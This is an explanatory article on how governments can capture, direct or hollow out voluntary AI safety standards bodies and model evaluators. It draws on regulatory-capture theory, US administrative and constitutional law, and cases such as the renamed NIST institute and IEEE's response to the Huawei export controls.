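# Government capture and hollowing-out of voluntary AI safety standards bodies

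## What are voluntary AI safety standards bodies, and what do they need from governments?

Voluntary AI safety standards bodies are organisations that write safety standards for artificial intelligence, test AI models against them or vouch for the testers, where no law requires developers to take part. Some are private committees of engineers. Some are private organisations, here called evaluators, that test models or check developers' safety claims. Others are government institutes without regulatory power, so developers hand over models for testing by agreement. A voluntary standard is a published technical or procedural requirement that binds nobody until a law, a contract or a purchaser adopts it.

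A test result is useful only if the people who produced it were free to report the opposite, and governments can take that freedom away. Government capture occurs when a government uses its power over a body to make the body's findings or standards serve the government's own ends instead of their stated purpose. Hollowing-out is slower and less visible. The body keeps its name but loses its staff, money, leadership, access or right to publish. Both work through things that the bodies need from governments.

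### Four jobs

A safety standard requires four jobs. Someone has to write it, deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as a pass. Someone has to test models against it. Someone has to accredit the testers, checking that they are competent and have no stake in the result. And someone has to enforce the result, for example by blocking a sale or imposing a fine. One American agency does most of this for cars. The Associated Press points out in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. No American agency has that role in AI.

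There is a case for keeping the four jobs apart anyway. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff, methods or status, and that whoever decides which organisations may evaluate should run no evaluations. They are writing about private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems, but the same reasoning applies here. They also find that nobody has yet set up the criteria or institutions for accreditation, the job of certifying AI evaluators. The nearest thing is ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for firms that audit and certify a company's AI management system, but it covers the company's procedures, so a firm could meet it without knowing how to measure whether a model helps people build weapons.

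### Who does what

| Body | Owner | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Private: the joint AI subcommittee of two international standards organisations | Writes standards |
| IEEE | Private: a professional association of engineers | Writes standards |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Private: the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations | Writes standards, many at the European Commission's request |
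| ANSI (American National Standards Institute) | Private non-profit | Accredits the organisations that write American standards |
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | State: US Department of Commerce | Writes guidance and studies how to measure things |
| National AI safety institutes | State | Test models and write guidance on testing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Private: an association of large AI developers | Writes guidance on good practice |
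| MLCommons | Private: a consortium of companies and academics | Writes benchmarks and tests models with them |
| METR, Apollo Research | Private evaluators | Test models |

The right-hand column omits enforcement because none of these bodies can fine a developer or stop a release. The middle column simplifies the facts. ISO is a private organisation, but its members are national standards bodies, some of which are part of their governments. State bodies also often do several jobs. For example, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency revised in September 2026, lists testing alongside the development of guidelines and standards.

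The American safety institute is part of NIST. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both belong to an international network of such institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises.

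### How a voluntary standard gains force

Voluntary standards still shape what companies build, as Coglianese (2022) observes in a teaching guide for law schools, and lawmakers can make them binding through incorporation by reference. Agencies routinely name a private document in a rule, and from then on a breach of the document is a breach of the rule. The Access Board, which writes federal accessibility requirements, told NIST that its rules incorporate about 25 voluntary standards, on subjects from web pages to playground surfaces. The Consumer Product Safety Commission took the safety requirements for products containing button batteries from a private standard, UL 4200A, but wrote its own labeling requirements for the battery packets because it found that no existing standard met the statute's demands.

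Purchasing rules work faster. In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use new software only if its producer attested to compliance with SP 800-218, NIST's guidance on secure software development, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*. NIST had no power to require this of software companies, but the government could require it as their customer. OMB had imposed the requirement by memorandum, and its director, Russell Vought, withdrew it by another on 23 January 2026. A government can also set purchasing terms without relying on a standards body. In December 2025 OMB set contract terms for the language models that agencies buy to enforce the administration's own principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, as Edwards (2026) reports in *White House AI Action Plan*.

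In European law, a harmonised standard is one that a private body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding law.

Courts can also use voluntary standards. In a negligence case, the court must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side can cite an industry standard as evidence of what that means. The standard is not conclusive, because American judges have held since the 1930s that a whole industry's custom can fall short. Connecticut has tried to give such evidence a more definite role through a May 2026 law. As Kalkar and colleagues summarize it, companies that pass a check by a state-approved evaluator can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

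### The American preference for private standards

In principle, US law directs the government to use voluntary standards. President Clinton signed the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 on 7 March 1996, according to *NTTAA*, an archived page from the government's standards website. The Act turned into law an existing policy from the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119. The circular's 1993 version already told agencies to rely on voluntary standards whenever feasible.

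The current version, OMB (2016), requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their purchasing and regulation instead of "government-unique" ones, unless that would be inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical. An agency that prefers its own standard must send OMB its reasons through NIST. A standard counts as "consensus" only if the body's process is open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. The body must also follow due process, which means published procedures, adequate notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way of resolving conflicts. Participants must be able to appeal on procedural grounds, and the outcome must have general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

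OMB counts test methods as standards, so the Circular covers protocols for testing AI models. It is less clear how the AI bodies would fare under it. Guidance that developers write among themselves would have trouble meeting the balance requirement. NIST's guidance doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a government agency writes it and private companies are among its main users.

The rule's preference for private standards protects private bodies mainly where they have already finished a standard. Even there, its wording gives them little protection, because OMB's definition of "impractical" covers any standard that would be less useful than another, and the agency itself makes that judgement. In practice, agencies seldom report using this exception. Reczek (2025), in *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, counted two new government-unique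 standards among the 23 agencies that reported for fiscal year 2024, and 83 still in use altogether. The count excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. Agencies also need not list a standard of their own on the reporting form where no similar private one exists. This leaves a large gap for the most advanced AI models, because where no committee has finished a standard, an agency may write its own without it appearing in the count.

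In the same Circular, OMB encourages agencies to participate fully in private standards bodies, including in voting and governance. Staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, worked on voluntary standards for 88 products or hazards in fiscal year 2024. Officials routinely take part in standards committees, and many committees would lose useful expertise without them.

### One test, from request to report

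A body may need six things from a government: a legal mandate, money, staff, access to models or classified facts, recognition, and freedom to publish. Suppose that a developer is about to release a model, and a government institute wants to know whether it would help someone with no scientific training to make a pathogen more dangerous. (Evaluators call this an uplift test, because it compares what people manage with the model and without it.)

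The institute first needs a mandate to ask developers for access to their models. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government can see certain models up to 30 days before release, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* explains. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The final order also makes clear that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so developers may decline the institute's requests. Developers negotiate some of what they agree to in private. By July the government was in talks with companies about voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind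 closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details of the process were still confidential.

If the developer agrees, the institute needs a test method, which standards writing can help supply. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for public comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about exactly this kind of test. The institute also needs money for computing power and trial participants. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. An evaluator short of public money can let the developer pay. Kalkar and colleagues compare that arrangement with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another.

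Staff are harder to find than money. The test requires people who understand both microbiology and language models. Few people do, and many of them work for the developers. A government employer also has salary caps, but it can offer security clearances, which a private evaluator cannot. Testers may need classified information to judge whether the model's answer about a pathogen is correct and dangerous.

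The developer controls access to the model itself, and there are degrees of it. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets the minimum at open-ended querying and treats access to the model's internal workings as the ideal. Who actually runs the model matters too. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the records of the institutes' three joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing for the exercise of July 2025, but the records show no Kenyan run of a model in any exercise, and none by Canada either. In the twelve African evaluation projects that they also studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding or model access behind it never reached more than partial independence. (They concede that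 their definitions build in some of this result.)

If the institute's finding is bad, the developer will want its trade secrets kept out of the report, and officials may worry about publishing instructions for misuse or embarrassing an industry they have promised to support. To protect the secrets, Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the oversight body, and give the public a structured statement of the overall result, the test conditions and the test's limitations. Someone could still block publication. A government institute can also keep issuing guidance on how to test while its own test results go unpublished. On 8 November 2026, about two weeks before NIST released the draft on uplift tests, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

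If the report does come out, its effect depends on recognition. The developer might lose a contract under a purchasing rule that takes the finding into account, or a court might admit the finding as evidence. Without such recognition, the developer can read the report, disagree and release the model on schedule.

Private bodies have different needs. METR could run the same test with donated money and no statutory authority, but it would still need the developer to provide the model and the government to provide anything classified. A committee such as SC 42 does not work with models directly. Governments can lend it experts, but it mostly needs their recognition, because AI companies can ignore a standard that no law or large buyer requires.

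## When is government influence capture rather than oversight?

A body that depends on a government for money, access and recognition will often do what the government asks, and most of these requests are ordinary administration. Scholars have written a great deal about capture, but mostly about the opposite case, in which an industry bends the government to its own ends.

The best-known form of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but at 14,000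 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have associated it with him ever since. He also mentioned the reverse possibility, that a group might be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes".

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tightened the definition of capture to cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. On their account, anyone who alleges capture should show more than that the industry benefited from a rule. They should state what the public interest is in a form that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and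 show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss complain that people routinely accept too little evidence of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission would become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected them to.

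### What changes when the government does the bending

Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than industry, such as labor unions, can capture a regulator. Extending the concept to capture by a government takes more than replacing the word "industry" with "government."

Capture by a government needs a different test from capture by a company. Carpenter and Moss mention one measure of the public interest, the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or their representatives. That works well enough for judging an oil company's influence, but it is close to useless for an elected government's, because the government would be judged by its own decisions. A better test is the purpose that the body has published for itself or that its founding law gives it. If an institute exists to find out whether AI models are dangerous, readers should still be able to learn that from its reports.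 Government capture therefore means turning findings or standards away from their *stated* purpose. This test also has a weakness, since a government can lawfully rewrite the purpose of an institute that it owns.

Influence is also weaker evidence of capture when it comes from a government than when it comes from an industry. An oil company should not give orders to its inspectors, but a government often has a duty to give orders to an institute it funds. A government can also act directly, while an industry has to persuade, hire or frighten officials because, as Stigler put it, only the state has the power to coerce. A body that knows the government has this power may comply before anyone asks.

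Intent still matters, but so does the degree of capture. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new policy and agency. In safety testing, weak capture can quickly become strong. An underpowered tester still catches some dangers, but one that passes every model the government favours is worse than none, because people rely on its results.

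### Absorption, direction and hollowing-out

These three terms describe what has happened to a standards body. Whether that amounts to capture depends on why officials acted and how their actions affected the body's findings.

*Absorption* is the transfer of a body, or of its function, into the state. If a ministry buys a private testing laboratory and makes its staff civil servants, but leaves the laboratory's budget, methods and right to publish unchanged, it has only absorbed the laboratory. A government can also absorb the function without taking over the body, by opening its own institute to do the same job and naming that institute in the law.

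*Direction* is government control over what a formally separate body studies, concludes or publishes. For example, a private standards committee might keep all its staff and funding but have to clear every draft with a ministry before it votes. The committee is still private, but officials decide what it can conclude. An official who sits on the committee, argues for a position and loses the vote has taken part in its work without directing it.

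*Hollowing-out* deprives a body of the means to do its work while the body continues to exist in name. For example, an institute's director's post might stand empty for two years while a third of its testers leave without being replaced. The institute has the same owner as before and no official dictates its conclusions, but it produces fewer and worse reports. The American institute at NIST has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and this is also hollowing-out if officials took away its right to publish.

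Hollowing-out is the hardest of the three to see, and the law does least about it. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how presidents weaken an agency without changing the law that created it. A president can leave posts unfilled, sideline the agency's experts, move its resources elsewhere, load it with busywork or damage its reputation. The paper contrasts this with "substantive" deregulation, in which an administration repeals or weakens a particular rule. Repealing a rule usually requires public procedures, opponents can challenge the repeal in court, and the next administration can reverse it fairly easily. Weakening the agency itself happens largely out of public view. Congress exempted agency management and personnel from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies must act, and the Act generally does not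 apply to the President.

Freeman and Jacobs treat the first Trump administration as perhaps the most extreme recent example. They also cite Nixon, who refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, and Reagan, who deliberately understaffed agencies, and they warn that a president of any party could use the same tools. The agencies they discuss have statutory duties. A voluntary AI institute may be even more exposed, because if no statute requires it to test anything, it can stop testing without breaking the law.

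A general budget cut can hollow out a standards body without anyone intending it, and so can AI companies hiring away its staff. The public loses the same expertise as it would if the weakening were deliberate, but only deliberate weakening could count as capture.

### Five tests

Freeman and Jacobs list administrative law's norms for official conduct as procedural regularity, transparency, rationality and accountability. Five questions apply similar norms to a single decision about a standards body.

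One test is whether the body followed its own due process. If a minister dislikes a draft standard and the committee reopens it, gives notice, takes comments and votes again, the minister has used the same rules as everyone else. If the text changes after the vote and no one can say who changed it, the process was not followed. This is often hard to check from outside, since private standards bodies have few duties to keep records. Following due process also doesn't rule out capture, because a committee packed with new appointees can follow every procedure.

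One test is whether officials gave a reason that someone else could check. An outsider can check a claim like "We cut every laboratory in the department by 10%", but not one like "The work no longer reflects our values", even if it is sincere.

The question that comes closest to the intent Carpenter and Moss require is whether officials would have acted the same way if the finding had gone the other way. It is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened. There are usually clues, such as whether officials adopted the rule before they knew the result, or whether they also applied it to findings they welcomed. A run of decisions might settle the question, though a single decision seldom does.

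One test is whether people can appeal a decision to someone who did not make it. Private bodies can offer such appeals, as states can. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering and computing degrees, which publishes its criteria and has a formal appeals procedure. Many legitimate management decisions allow no appeal, so the lack of one is only a warning sign of capture.

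One sign of capture is that a body's name still lends credibility to work it no longer controls. When a government closes an institute, people know to stop relying on it, but if the government keeps the institute's name and writes the reports itself, readers will go on trusting them for expertise the institute no longer has.

### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a government institute finds that a new model gives untrained people real help in making a pathogen, and a security agency classifies the report. The agency has an obvious reason to keep the details secret. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable limit on such secrecy, though it proposes the limit for AI developers' records of their own decisions. Anyone who withholds information should state why and for how long, and classification should cover the content of a record but never its existence.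 Under that rule, the public would learn that the institute had tested the model, that the agency was withholding the report, and until when. A judge or legislator with a security clearance could check the agency's reason.

Even an honest agency will classify a larger share of bad results than good ones, because reports on dangerous models contain more dangerous detail. The fair comparison is between overall verdicts, which contain no such detail. If officials announce the verdict when a model passes and hide it when a model fails, they are protecting the release, which is capture. If the model is already on sale, however, attackers would learn from an announced failure which model to use, so officials could defend a short delay with a fixed end date while the developer repairs it. They could not defend letting the institute list the model as "tested" in the meantime, since most readers would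 take that to mean it had passed.

*A new government moves its own institute from studying bias to studying cyberattacks.* Freeman and Jacobs expressly exclude ordinary policy differences from structural deregulation, because enforcement priorities are expected to change between administrations. Choosing priorities is a value judgement, so political reasons count little against the government, and voters and legislators can object. If the government announces the change, the institute's name misleads nobody, so this is oversight. It would start to look like capture if the government dropped the bias research a week after an embarrassing finding, or withheld reports the institute had already finished. If the government announced the new priority but never hired anyone who understood cyberattacks, the institute would be hollow, even if the priority was a good one.

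*A legislature overrules a private board by open statute.* A board of engineers sets a safety threshold, and the legislature enacts a looser one. This is oversight because the legislature debated in public and voted on the record, a court can hear a constitutional challenge, and a later legislature can repeal the law. The board's own threshold also stays on record, where anyone can compare it with the statute. The case still resembles capture on two tests, since the board's due process had no effect on the outcome and the legislators would almost certainly have left the threshold alone had they liked it. It would be capture if the statute made the board issue the looser threshold as its own expert judgement.

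*A ministry supplies all of a charity's funds.* The charity tests models and publishes what it finds. The ministry has not yet made a decision that could be tested for capture, so the charity is exposed to capture but has not been captured. The useful evidence will be whether the ministry renews the charity's grant as readily after an unwelcome report as after a welcome one, and whether it published its renewal criteria beforehand.

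The worst outcome here might never show up in that evidence. The charity's staff may soften a report because they fear for next year's grant, even if no official has said anything to them. This isn't government capture by the definition, because no official used any power, but the report is just as misleading. The remedy is to change how the money reaches the people who judge the work. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, and whose research and review committees evaluate projects independently of both sponsors. They also describe Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board's first six years, but the Board can continue after that only if Meta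 adds more. A ministry could fund the charity the same way, but the charity would still depend on the ministry once the trust needed more money.

### The democratic mandate

When a government official overrules a committee of unelected engineers, the obvious objection to calling it capture is that elected governments have a democratic mandate that private experts lack.

Research on private standard-setting strengthens the objection. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli write that governments handed rulemaking to international private bodies partly because regulators lacked expertise and resources. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms and interviewed over 200 people about three such bodies: the International Accounting Standards Board, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011),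 they report that politics in these bodies was conducted in technical language, and that influence went to those who learned of proposals early and presented a united position. American interests tended to prevail in financial rules and European interests in product rules, because each side's domestic institutions suited the international body in that field. If governments leave such a committee alone, power therefore stays with whoever is best organised.

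The objection is right about value judgments, such as how much extra help with a pathogen is too much and which risks deserve funding. Experts have no special authority on such questions. Kalkar and colleagues would leave it to lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent checks, and would stop evaluators from deciding for themselves which risks call for regulation. But an electoral mandate cannot change what happened in a test. If untrained volunteers did twice as well with the model as without it, officials may decide that the risk is acceptable, provided they say so and do not alter the result.

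A mandate also requires voters to know who did what, which they can learn from an open statute but not from a quiet call to an institute's director. In countries with a separately elected legislature, the mandate is also divided. Freeman and Jacobs argue that a president who disables an agency may be encroaching on the power of Congress, which gave the agency its job. Officials who intervene also do not always speak for the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups that might try to sway a central AI regulator because AI threatens their income, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry.

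Measurement is hard to separate from value judgments. The choice of volunteers, tasks and time limits affects the result of an uplift test, and each choice can favour one side. A government can fairly ask for a say in those choices before the test starts, but changing them after the result is known looks much more like an attempt to choose the result.

### Industry got there first

Another objection is that government pressure may free a standards body from industry capture. AI companies supply much of the field's expertise and money, so they may already control a body that looks independent.

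There is some evidence for the worry. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that industry influences policy through agenda-setting. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's followers had worried about strict rules that keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues list private regulators among the intermediaries through which companies can influence policymakers, and these could include standards bodies. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, but that was in early 2024. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed news coverage around major global AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's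 *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, with methods like those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Neither study measured how far companies control any particular standards body.

A government that suspects industry capture can pay for consumer groups and academics to take part, require members to disclose who funds them, or insist that no single interest holds a majority. These measures change who takes part without dictating what the committee finds. Wei and colleagues recommend similar ones, including independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society. If officials instead remove the companies' engineers, appoint their own people and have the committee adopt a text the ministry drafted, the committee is no more independent than it was before.

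An accusation of capture can also be a pretext. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that allege capture when it suits their interests, and officials can make the same accusation against a body whose findings they dislike. Those officials should have to meet the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for claims of capture, and show that companies deliberately moved the body's work away from its purpose. Finding industry employees on the committee is not enough, since nearly every technical committee has some.

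Government and industry may also want the same thing. Birhane and colleagues use the phrase "government complicity" in their subtitle. A developer that wants to release a model and a ministry that wants its country to lead in AI would both welcome a clean test result. The government then cannot serve as the check on the industry, and the evaluator needs protection from both.

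## By what means can a government control or weaken a standards body?

A government can control or weaken a standards body in at least eleven ways, and which ones it can use depends mostly on who owns the body. A department can rewrite its own institute's job in an afternoon. It can't do this to a private committee, so it has to work through the committee's money, members, customers or fear of prosecution. The legal powers below are those of the US federal government, and the speeds are rough estimates.

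| Means | Legal power needed | Speed | Can outsiders see it? | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the mandate or name | A department's order, or a new statute if Congress fixed the mandate | Days for an order | Yes, officials usually announce it | Easy on paper |
| Appointing and removing leaders | The power to appoint | A day to remove, months or years to replace | Dismissals yes, long vacancies less so | Moderate: a successor starts without the experience |
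| Cutting money and staff | Control of budgets, grants and hiring | Weeks to a year | Partly: budgets are public, resignations often aren't | Hard: specialists find other jobs |
| Classifying or stopping publication | Classification authority, or an ordinary instruction to staff | Immediate | Barely: outsiders see only an absence | Easy in law, but old test results lose their value |
| Moving the function to another agency | An executive order, or a statute if Congress assigned the function | Days to order, months to carry out | Yes | Hard once expertise and access have moved |
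| Terms in contracts and access agreements | The other side's consent | As long as the negotiation | Seldom | Easy at renewal, hard before |
| Granting or withdrawing recognition | A statute, regulation or purchasing rule | A day for a memorandum, often years for a regulation | Yes | As hard as issuing another such document |
| A deadline, with a threat to write the standard | Authority to issue a government standard | Months | Only if the threat is public | Hard once companies have adapted to the government's text |
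| Sanctions and export controls | Powers that Congress has delegated | Overnight | The rule yes, its side effects less so | Slow |
| Informal pressure | None | Minutes | Only if someone talks | Hard: there is nothing to repeal |
| Undisclosed influence in committees | None | Years | No | Very hard once products contain the standard |

### Inside the state

Congress did not create the AI institute at NIST, so the executive branch could rename it twice without a vote. A government can also weaken an agency by leaving posts vacant and cutting staff, which attracts less notice than a new name. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes vacancies and cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, power systems and other infrastructure. As of June 2026, CISA had had no Senate-confirmed head since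 Trump took office. The administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House was proposing to cut its budget by a further $700 million.

Governments also choose the leaders of some nominally private bodies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that sets standards for auditors.

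A department can stop a government institute from publishing simply by telling the staff to hold their reports, as seems to have happened at the American AI institute. Classifying the reports would leave more of a trail, because someone with the authority has to mark them.

A government can also leave an institute alone and give the important work to other agencies. Under Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary testing, CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) are jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, has only a consultative role. A decent argument for this arrangement is that the NSA is better equipped than NIST to handle secrets. The Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury, though it knows the security threats to banks, has the expertise to lead a government-wide effort.

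### Outside the state

A private evaluator can refuse a government contract, but refusing badly hampers its work if it needs classified information that only the government can supply. In exchange for that information, the government may require a clause that lets officials review a report before publication. The clause can protect real secrets, but officials can also use it to delay an embarrassing report until the model has been on sale for months. Outsiders rarely see the contract, so they can't tell which is happening.

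A government can weaken a standards body by withdrawing official recognition of its standards, which gives companies less reason to use them. When OMB withdrew its secure-software mandate, NIST's guidance did not change, but software companies lost a large reason to follow it. A government could do the same to a private AI standard it disliked, and the committee that wrote the standard could not appeal because the withdrawal would not be a decision about the committee's own work.

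Deadlines are harder to judge. Committees can be slow, and companies that would rather have no standard can make them slower, so a government may be right to say it will write the standard itself if the committee misses a deadline. American agencies are already free to do so under OMB's circular. But the threat gives the committee a strong incentive to adopt whatever draft officials have said they can accept.

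Undisclosed influence is the slowest method and leaves the least evidence. An agency needs only a committee seat, or a member willing to present its proposal as their own. The best-known suspected case is the NSA's role in a cryptographic standard.

### The president's power to fire

For about ninety years, American law let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its founding statute allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) because it considered the commission's duties mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", not executive. Dozens of other boards and commissions have similar clauses.

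In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Their dismissal letters contained no accusation of wrongdoing, only the statement that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled for Trump 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

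The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so any official who wields part of that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court, and the Court counts all three as executive. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the decision unsettles a practice dating to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept for-cause removal protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition".

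The director of the AI institute at NIST can be dismissed for any reason, including an accurate report. The default rule, which the Supreme Court has recognised since the early nineteenth century, is that whoever has the power to appoint an official can also remove them. *Humphrey's Executor* never protected the institute, because that case concerned whether Congress may limit removal by statute, and the institute has no statute containing such a limit. Career staff have separate civil-service protections, although the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have implications for those too. Even without dismissing any of its scientists, NIST could assign them all to other work.

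*Slaughter* matters more for any replacement. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress could establish and fund an independent authority to test, and perhaps license, advanced AI models. Licensing would almost certainly count as executive power, because the Court says an agency exercises that power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The president could then fire the authority's leaders at will.

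An authority that only tested models handed over voluntarily would have a better case for protection from presidential removal. The Supreme Court left standing the observation that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be subject to such removal. That exception may be tiny. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts's examples of offices without executive power were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. Congress may thus have to choose between a testing agency that can demand access to models and one whose leaders are hard to fire, and the second may not be possible.

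### When pressure becomes coercion

An official who calls an evaluator to complain about a report usually breaks no law, but the First Amendment bars the government from suppressing private speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that officials also may not suppress speech they dislike indirectly, by using the "threat of invoking legal sanctions and other means of coercion" against a third party.

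The Court unanimously reaffirmed the rule in *National Rifle Association of America, Petitioner v. Maria T. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) claimed that Vullo, as head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had coerced companies she regulated into dropping it as a customer to punish it for promoting guns. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses that the case came up on appeal from a dismissal, so the justices had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true, and the NRA would still have to prove them at trial. Coercion alone may also not be enough. Hudson (2024), in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, notes that Justice Jackson said in a concurring opinion that a plaintiff must separately show how the coercion violated the First Amendment.

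Less than a month later, the Court made such cases look much harder to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed the platforms to censor them. The Court held 6 to 3 that they lacked standing to seek an injunction (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*). The main weakness in the evidence of past censorship was the lack of specific findings about what caused any particular act of moderation, according to the Court's summary of the decision (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). Because the plaintiffs wanted only to stop future pressure, their past injuries mattered only as evidence of what might happen next.

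Suppose an official tells an AI developer that its export licences may run into trouble unless it stops giving an evaluator access to its models, and the developer complies. To win a lawsuit, the evaluator would have to prove that the official made a threat rather than an argument, and did so to punish or suppress what the evaluator publishes. It would also have to prove that the threat caused the developer to cut off access, which is probably the hardest part because a developer has its own reasons for avoiding critical reports and can cite any of them. To get an injunction, the evaluator would also need evidence that the official was likely to do the same again.

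Causation is easier to show if the official threatens the evaluator directly, since the evaluator knows why it withdrew its report. It would still have to sue a government that may be paying or briefing it. Its case would also be stronger over a report than over, say, a refusal to accredit a laboratory, which is less obviously speech. The law gives private bodies some protection from written threats but very little from hints. A government institute has no First Amendment claim when its own department silences it, because the amendment protects private speakers from the government, not one part of the government from another.

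### IEEE and Huawei

Export controls can disrupt a standards body even when no official intends it. In 2019 IEEE, the engineers' association, claimed 422,000 members in more than 160 countries, according to the Associated Press's *Tech group eases stance on Huawei as Beijing lashes back* (2019). More than half of them lived outside the United States, but IEEE is a New York corporation and must obey American law.

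On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. Anyone sending them goods, software or technical information covered by the export rules now needed a licence. An email or a conversation can count as an export under those rules, and violators risk fines or prison.

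IEEE then had to work out what this meant for a scientific society. In guidance dated 22 May, IEEE (2019) said that companies on the list and their employees could remain members, submit articles and speak at open conferences. They could not see other people's manuscripts before IEEE had accepted them, which ruled out ordinary peer review. They also could not join closed technical discussions, or order an IEEE coffee mug for shipment from the United States. (IEEE dealt with standards work in a separate statement.)

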